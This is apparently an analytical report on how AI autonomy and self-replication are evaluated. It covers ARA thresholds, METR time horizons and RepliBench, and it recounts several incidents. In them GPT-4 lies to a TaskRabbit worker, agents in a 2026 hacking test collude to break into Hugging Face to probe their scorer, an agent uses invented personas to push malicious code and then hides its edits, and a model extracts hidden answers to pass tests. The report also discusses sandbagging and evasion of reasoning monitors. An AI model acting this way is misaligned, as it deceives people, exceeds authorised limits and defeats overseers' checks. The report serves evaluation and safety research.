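| Meaning | What two observers would check | Whether a capability test can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided completion | The result, and whether anyone added information about the task | Yes |
| Permission | The settings and written rules | No, because it isn't an ability |
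| Unrequested action | The log, compared with limits written beforehand | It can show that the agent is able to do it, but not how often it would |
| Self-support | Whether the agent obtains money, computing power and working copies | Yes, though usually one part at a time |

To find out how often an agent takes unrequested actions, testers have to run it many times without asking for those actions. METR was still mostly testing capabilities in 2024, when Barnes told Filan that it might later have to test models' inclinations or the controls around the models.

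### Autonomous replication and adaptation

ARC's term for self-support is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* defines a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
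- install its own weights (the parameters) and its agent software on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

A model can meet the definition without stealing its own weights or otherwise escaping from its developer. ARC wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if someone else leaked or stole the weights. A thief could give the model its own weights and train it further to replicate well, so its inability to escape from the developer would no longer offer any protection.

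ARC also assumed that no human would resist. Barnes said her team did not consider when people would notice the copies and shut them down, or whether the model could compete for work with many other AIs. It assumed the worst case, and that a model which managed the steps in a test could do them on a large scale. A short calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each copy earns enough to add a fraction *g* of a new copy every month, and people shut down a fraction *s* of all copies every month. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* months is

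$$N_t = N_0 \left[(1+g)(1-s)\right]^t$$

As an invented example, if *g* is 0.2 and nobody resists, 100 copies become about 890 in a year. If people shut down a quarter of the copies each month, only about 28 are left, even though the model's ability is the same. Nobody can measure *s* in a laboratory, because it depends on how well police, cloud companies and banks work together. If evaluators set *s* to zero, they can assess ARA by testing the model, but some models will then count as capable of ARA even though people could eliminate their copies.

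### Whether ARA is a good danger threshold

The main argument for using ARA as the danger threshold is that once a model can spread by itself, people can no longer put a firm limit on what it might do. Testing one agent for a few hours reveals little about what a million copies could do in several years. The copies could pay for further training or develop a particular skill, such as designing biological weapons. Even if they committed only crude crimes like blackmail, a million copies would do a lot of damage. Barnes made the related point that the harm from most inventions is self-limiting because a person has to decide to use them each time, while an agent that seeks power and works without people has no such limit.

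*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that people discuss autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) too little as a danger in its own right. One commenter replied that ARA began mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure. The commenter also said that Paul Christiano regretted how far people had come to treat ARA as the danger itself.

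METR may have moved in the same direction. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, reports that METR's researchers thought rogue agents could make substantial sums from scams and that authorities probably couldn't shut down well-hidden groups of them. METR nevertheless gave a specific replication threshold lower priority than general autonomy and the ability to adapt. The two positions are compatible, because an agent that can adapt to almost any obstacle is worrying whether or not it can rent a server. However, a machine-written summary is weak evidence for METR's reasons.

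ARA makes sense as one danger threshold among several. It fits the risk that a model escapes or that someone steals it. It is a poor guide to misuse, since a person who wants help with a weapon will pay for the computing. A model may also become dangerous at hacking before it reaches the ARA threshold, because an agent can break into a company's systems while running on servers that the agent's developer pays for.

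### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story about GPT-4 acting autonomously involves TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. OpenAI gave only an outline of the episode when it released the model, and Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* noted that some details were unclear. The evaluators, ARC Evals, later published the log in *The TaskRabbit example*, explaining that the episode had attracted more attention than they expected.

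The researchers' prompt gave GPT-4 the overall goal of ARA. In it, they told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening a 2Captcha account also required solving a CAPTCHA, so they told GPT-4 to hire a human to do it. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out the model's browser instructions and interpreted ambiguous ones generously.

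GPT-4 logged in, wrote an advertisement offering $20, picked a worker and sent him the details for the new account, which he created. When GPT-4 tried to log in to 2Captcha, there was another CAPTCHA, and its next step was to delegate the puzzle to a copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. The researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent him a screenshot, and he replied with the answer.

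The website presented a second puzzle, and the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told him it had a vision impairment, and he solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 gave him five stars, a kind review and a 10% tip, but by the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the run, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

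This is weak evidence that GPT-4 can complete tasks unaided, since it failed even after a person had rewritten a crucial step. It is no evidence that GPT-4 can support itself, because the researchers provided the money and the accounts. GPT-4 also did not think of hiring a human itself. A person carried out each browser action and could have stopped at any point.

The published log contains no instruction to deceive the worker, and the researcher didn't suggest the excuse GPT-4 gave. But the prompt had already given GPT-4 a false name to use with strangers, and ARC removed the exact wording of the opening instructions from the log. Because the lie served an assigned goal under an assigned false identity, it is at most a borderline case of unrequested action. It also happened in a single run, which can't show how often GPT-4 would do the same.

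ARC wanted to find out what was just beyond the model's abilities, so it helped the model. Tests run with such help are poor evidence that the model acted on its own, and in the later tests with twelve tasks ARC stopped helping agents that got stuck.

### The AutoGPT programs

In spring 2023, hobbyists began connecting GPT-4 to programs such as Auto-GPT that let it pursue a goal over many steps. The user enters a large task, and the model divides it into smaller ones, works through them and keeps track of what remains. Barnes pointed out that nobody has to design the sequence of steps in advance. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, told ARC Evals that OpenAI's description of the evaluators' tests had inspired him. The evaluators thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, had appeared independently.

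Public agent programs mostly changed what GPT-4 was permitted to do. A user who let one run commands without asking gave GPT-4 wide freedom to act, but this didn't make the model better at finishing the job. ARC built its own agents to perform about as well as the public ones, so the failure of ARC's agents on all but the easiest tasks is a reasonable guide to what the public agents could do.

By the definition above, the subtasks an agent invents aren't unrequested actions as long as they serve the user's task and stay within the agent's permissions, though they can make it look as if the agent has goals of its own. The programs didn't support themselves either, since GPT-4's weights stayed on OpenAI's servers and someone had to pay for every call to the model.

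### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running internally. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had blocked internet access and meant the agents to work separately, but it had not applied all the safeguards it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, then got onto the internet through that service.

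METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. They gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

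Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden string without breaking into anything, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the string, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

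The attack on another company is strong evidence of unrequested action. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only the assigned software, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised. One hesitated, then carried on after another agent messaged it to go ahead. The other agent had no authority to give permission, so the action was still unrequested. Several agents refused to take part.

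It is also good evidence of unaided work on a large scale. Agents divided the labour, coordinated for days and reached goals that METR thought none could have reached alone. Testing one agent alone would therefore underestimate what the group can do.

The incident provides little evidence about whether the agents could support themselves. OpenAI paid for the computing throughout, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. But the agents were working toward a passing score, not survival, so this doesn't show that they would have failed at replication.

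The 700 agents did not decide to attack independently. They read the same messages, and one agent coordinated much of the work. Nearly all the activity came from one unreleased model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour also depended on the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (about 22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

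OpenAI reported that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the company repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. METR's own findings are also limited, because the logs were so long that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. But the central facts don't depend on a subtle reading of the logs, since Hugging Face had independently disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the test.

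### Ten runs out of 122

Two weeks later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

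The overall rate of 8% conceals a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because the intervals assume independent runs and the runs weren't entirely independent. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had created. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

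The agents' actions count as unrequested because their task was to break into a simulated network, and access to the internet isn't permission to deceive strangers on it. Permission is still a difficult point, because AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and someone could argue that they broke no rule. AISI had also deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Observers would have agreed more easily if AISI had written the limits down.

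Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to think they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. The mistake probably encouraged the behaviour without fully explaining it, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, which matters for judging deceit but matters less to the maintainer, who would have had the malicious code in his project either way.

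### When autonomy begins

Autonomy in the general sense has no single starting date, because its forms appear at different times and each develops by degrees. ARC's tasks ranged from searching a computer for a password to nearly full replication, and it defines ARA by the extent to which a system can do these things. A regulator may still need a fixed point, such as the first model that completes an agreed set of tasks unaided half the time, but that point would be a convention, like the minimum driving age.

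A single striking incident can prove that an ability exists. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably maintain that agents are unable to break into a well-known company. It is a much worse measure of how a model usually behaves, because rare events turn up when people run a model often enough. If an agent does something once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

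The chance of at least one incident is about 1% in 100 runs and 95% in 30,000. A model that OpenAI runs tens of thousands of times may therefore produce an incident while an identical model in a small laboratory produces none.

A repeatable rate is a better sign of a tendency, if testers report the conditions. AISI measured its 21% rate for Mythos 5 on a hard hacking task, with internet access and the model's filters off, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference shows how much such a rate can vary. The best sign of ability is success without help, as in the attack on Hugging Face but not the TaskRabbit run.

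Waiting for a reliable rate before reacting would be unwise, though. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. An incident like that justifies testing the model fully at once. The rate can then help determine which safeguards the model needs.

Permission can't serve as a marker of onset, because a user could have given it to any model. The other three forms can:

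| Marker | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Strongest models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided completion of long tasks | Absent | Partial: many single steps, but only the easiest whole tasks | Present |
| Unrequested action with real effects | Absent | Partial: a lie in the service of an assigned task | Present, at rates that vary with the model and set-up |
| Self-support (ARA) | Absent | Partial: some components, but far from the whole | Many components present, but no public demonstration of the whole |

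The entries for GPT-3 rest on indirect evidence, mainly the poor hacking results of GPT-3.5, a stronger model. The GPT-4 entries rest on direct evidence. Barnes said in 2023 that models could already do many of the basic components of making money, getting resources and copying themselves, but ARC's agents were far from combining them.

The models of 2026 could attack real organisations without being asked before anyone had shown that they could support themselves. A threshold based only on ARA doesn't allow for that order. A developer who treated a model as safe until it was capable of full ARA could have cleared the one that broke into Hugging Face.

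## How autonomy is measured and what a failed test shows

Unaided task completion is the easiest form of autonomy to measure, and METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to do so. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed tasks to a single number

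METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks with the same instructions the agents get. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

Next, METR connects the model to an agent program and adjusts the program on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent on each test task, usually six to eight times, with limits on time and on how much text the model can write. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

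METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. Setting *p* to 80% gives

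$$t_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, while its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes (about the same as that of older models), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 0.59, which is a shallow curve:

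| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds, from the curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

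*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute a task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its measured 80% horizon is much shorter, so something besides length must make some tasks hard for it.

METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore depends largely on which tasks a model can do, and giving GPT-5 a few more tries would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

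Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. That is a good objection when deciding whether to give a model someone's job. In safety testing, the reliability that matters depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who loses little by failing and can try again may be content with a model that succeeds one time in ten, while an agent trying to keep itself running on its only server would need to be much more reliable.

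### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the newer models' horizons. The figures below are 50% horizons, with confidence intervals in brackets where available. The GPT-3.5 figure and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

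| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | not repeated |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds | not repeated |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | not repeated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
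| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not run | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The revised figures come from before the correction of March 2026, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

The horizon estimates show little sign of a break at GPT-4. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks large, at about sevenfold on the revised estimate, but the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was small. Over the 33 months between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, the horizon grew about 23-fold, or one doubling roughly every seven months, which matches the general trend.

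The comparison with GPT-3.5 also mixes two sets of tasks. METR did not repeat its tests on the three oldest models, partly because doing so would have required big changes to the agent program. On the original tasks, the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was closer to elevenfold. Neither figure is precise, since the top of GPT-4's interval is four times the bottom.

Any change in pace came later. METR's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, less than half the 196 days for the whole period. Lee warned in April that this acceleration might be a statistical artefact because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide.

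*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) directly estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the later growth look more impressive.

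The rise from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, which Lee puts at 40 minutes, took 21 months and was mostly within this easy range. The rise from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 was eighteenfold and took only 14 months, even though each step in that range is harder.

The flat stretch probably also makes GPT-4's horizon hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in its success rate changes the estimate a lot. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that GPT-4's interval overlaps substantially with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly better model from June 2024. Barnes's rule required evaluators to identify the first model significantly more capable than GPT-4, and they could not have relied on time horizons to do so.

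Time horizons vary with the task set. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the idea to a different benchmark, gives 24 minutes for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of just under five months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The reanalysis shows that the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

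By May 2026 the test could no longer measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, and an estimate from the new tasks may not be comparable with one from the old tasks.

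### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon doesn't directly measure ability in biology or persuasion. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth but very different levels, so a model can have a horizon of hours in one field and minutes in another.

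METR's task sets contain few long tasks. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR timed people on only five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for most of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its score, perhaps without meaning to, by training on similar problems.

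A handful of tasks can change the result. When METR used only tasks it had kept private, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic denied training on the public tasks, and the model seems to be unusually good at that type of problem. METR also tried counting all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be so shallow to allow for careless mistakes on easy tasks.

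Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about large effects on society, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. These are serious omissions for replication, because an agent paying for its own servers would have a limited budget, people would be trying to shut it down, and it could lose an account it couldn't replace through a single mistake.

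Figures from real work are lower. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (OpenAI's *Research acceleration*). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

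Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well and, by Naam's account, might be as much as ten times faster. Attackers are also usually new to the system they are attacking, and they can tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Hacking is therefore closer to METR's tasks than most research is, so Naam's figures are less reassuring about hacking than about automated research.

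Models are also still weak at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent program. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it used trial submissions to discover what the hidden tests were checking. The horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

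| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring programming skill, but it can hide a danger, because an agent that fails a task by breaking into the software scoring it has shown that it can hack.

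### Tests of replication

A time horizon only indirectly measures whether a model can support itself, so AISI built RepliBench to test the components of replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) tested five models on its 86 tasks and counted the share of tasks that each model completed at least once in ten attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest version of each. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves and copy model weights out of simple security set-ups. They had trouble passing the identity checks that financial services require and setting up copies of an agent that would keep running reliably.

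Allowing ten attempts is lenient, because a model with only a 7% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has about a 50% chance of completing it at least once in ten. Real replication also requires the components to work in sequence. RepliBench is therefore good for identifying which obstacles remain, but a model that passes most of its task families is still far from being able to replicate itself.

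AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a rise in the success rate on these tests from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI cautioned that it had run them in simplified, controlled conditions and that a model that passed might still fail in the real world. For instance, nobody at a cloud company was looking for the copies. The rise still matters for choosing which models to test, because by 2025 evaluators could no longer point to failure on almost every component, as they could in 2023.

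### How much better tools and training can add

A failed test might only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much capability testers might be missing. The five- to twentyfold range that people often quote for such gains comes from their paper.

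One review of published work compared five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, agent programs, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and extra training data. It measured each improvement by how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the compute, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is five. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

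These estimates are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and each gain applied to particular tasks. For example, a browser does little for arithmetic. We also can't simply multiply the gains together, because two methods may fix the same weakness.

More recent evidence suggests that the gains from a better agent program shrink once a model already has a decent one. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better under the old system. METR had built both systems carefully, so the comparison is weak evidence about testing with a poor agent program. A tester with a poor program could miss a gain as large as the jump from 5% to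 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite for GPT-4 Turbo.

Training can add more to a model's capabilities than tools can. METR's time horizon estimates range from 5 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o, compared with 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. That is a four- to eightfold increase in seven months. OpenAI has not published enough about the two models for outsiders to know how much of the increase came from the new training. But an evaluator who had tested GPT-4o and allowed for a doubling from better elicitation would have underestimated what it could do if OpenAI had then given it the same training.

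The AI Security Institute (AISI) was similarly surprised by the results of a hacking test. It spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol may well have been unable to break in, but its failures gave very little indication of how soon another model would succeed. AISI described Astra's results as a minimum because the model's new behaviour suggested that it could do more.

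### Models that hold back

Testers have so far mostly worried that they haven't tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. A capable model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. It might have reason to if it recognises a test and works out that a high score would lead to restrictions.

METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the result as evidence that this was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

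Evaluators can rely on a model's written reasoning only if it reflects what the model is actually doing. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training may teach a model to leave it out, so METR credited OpenAI for not doing this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment and sometimes tried to get around restrictions, but METR found it reassuring that these problems were so easy to see. If the next model showed far fewer of them, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to hide them.

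OpenAI's later models have weakened this check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He expects future versions to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. Scores on some biology tests had also dropped slightly, which made him worry about sandbagging. A small drop could just as easily be noise or a side effect of stricter refusals, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

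Two other checks don't depend on the model reasoning honestly. Testers can pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, such as repairing a flaw instead of exploiting it. A model that does well on the harmless tasks but badly on the dangerous ones is either refusing or holding back. Testers can also train the model further on worked examples. A model that was hiding an ability may improve sharply after a few examples, while one that lacked it should improve slowly. Rewarding success without supplying examples is less reliable, because a model that always fails on purpose gives testers no successes to reward.

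Recognising a test does not always lower a model's score. Sol's attempts to exploit the scoring raised its apparent time horizon, so testers have to read successful runs as carefully as failed ones.

### When "cannot" is justified

The number of attempts limits what a failure can show. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is

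$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After six failed attempts, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 39%. After 100 failures it could still be 3%, and at that rate someone who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A claim that a model cannot do something should therefore state how many attempts its users could make. More test attempts will not strengthen the claim if they all use the same bad tools.

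The table lists what testers need to do before they can reasonably conclude that a model lacks a capability, and compares these steps with ARC's 2023 work on GPT-4.

| What testers need to have done | ARC's tests of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Tested a version at least as capable as the released one, and overcome its refusals | Not at first. ARC had weaker early versions, but later tested the released model and replaced many of its refusals. |
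| Improved the tools until further changes stopped helping | Partly. A person sometimes acted as the browser in the first tests, and ARC built better tools within months. |
| Trained the model further on the task or a close substitute | No. ARC had no access for this. |
| Made enough attempts to put a limit on the success rate | No. OpenAI's account gives no such limit. |
| Read the failures and supplied missing steps | Yes. Testers corrected mistakes and let the model continue. |
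| Checked for deliberate underperformance | Not formally, though GPT-4 also bungled ordinary steps that gave it no obvious reason to hold back. |
| Left a margin for later improvements | Not as a number, but the model was far from succeeding. |

In March 2023, the evidence showed only that early versions of GPT-4 had failed to replicate with the tools ARC had, even when people helped. The broader claim that GPT-4 cannot replicate gained support later that year from the released model's poor results on the twelve tasks, and in 2024 from GPT-4o's 100 failures, since GPT-4o was the better model.

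METR supplied the best evidence much later. Before OpenAI withdrew the March 2023 version of GPT-4, METR tested it on the enlarged set of tasks, using testing software it had been improving for more than two years, and measured the 3.5-minute horizon. If GPT-4 had a large hidden ability that only needed better tools, METR would have had a good chance of finding some of it, at least for software tasks.

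Further training for replication is the biggest remaining gap, but a rough calculation suggests that it wouldn't have been enough. GPT-4 took about 63 times GPT-3's compute, and its horizon was about 23 times as long. If that relationship held, a compute-equivalent gain of 20 would multiply GPT-4's horizon by about ten, to 35 minutes. The true effect would probably be smaller, because part of GPT-4's lead came from better algorithms rather than compute. Even if METR's human times were also too low by a factor of 2.3, GPT-4 would reach only about 80 minutes, well short of the seven hours at which testing would have to start in the illustrative buffer calculation.

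The same reasoning is much less reassuring for a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours. A tenfold gain would raise that to 120 hours, or three working weeks, so its testers could not treat further training as optional.

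## At what stage of a model's life testing should begin

Outsiders tested GPT-4 shortly before its release, early enough for the results to change OpenAI's plans but too late to prevent anything the model might have done during training. GPT-4 was too weak for the late timing to matter, but it matters much more for a model that can do tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

A developer can test before training starts, on checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) during training, before its own staff use the model, before release, and after release. Earlier testing can prevent more harm, but less of the model exists to test.

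### Before training

In 2023, Barnes wanted a model to pass an evaluation before its developer built a much larger one, as well as before release, because use inside a company or by its first customers could be almost as risky as release to everyone. Since the larger model doesn't exist yet, evaluators have to test the current one and judge how much further the developer can safely go. Under her rule, OpenAI would have needed good results on GPT-4 both to release it and to train a much larger model.

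METR's template for developers behind the frontier includes a "pre-scaleup safety case". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument can be that the model is unable to do the harm, that controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. In METR's version, the developer uses test results, forecasts from smaller models and records of what its models did to argue that the next round of training won't cross a danger threshold without the right safeguards. A third party must approve the case, and the developer may train only as far as the approved case allows.

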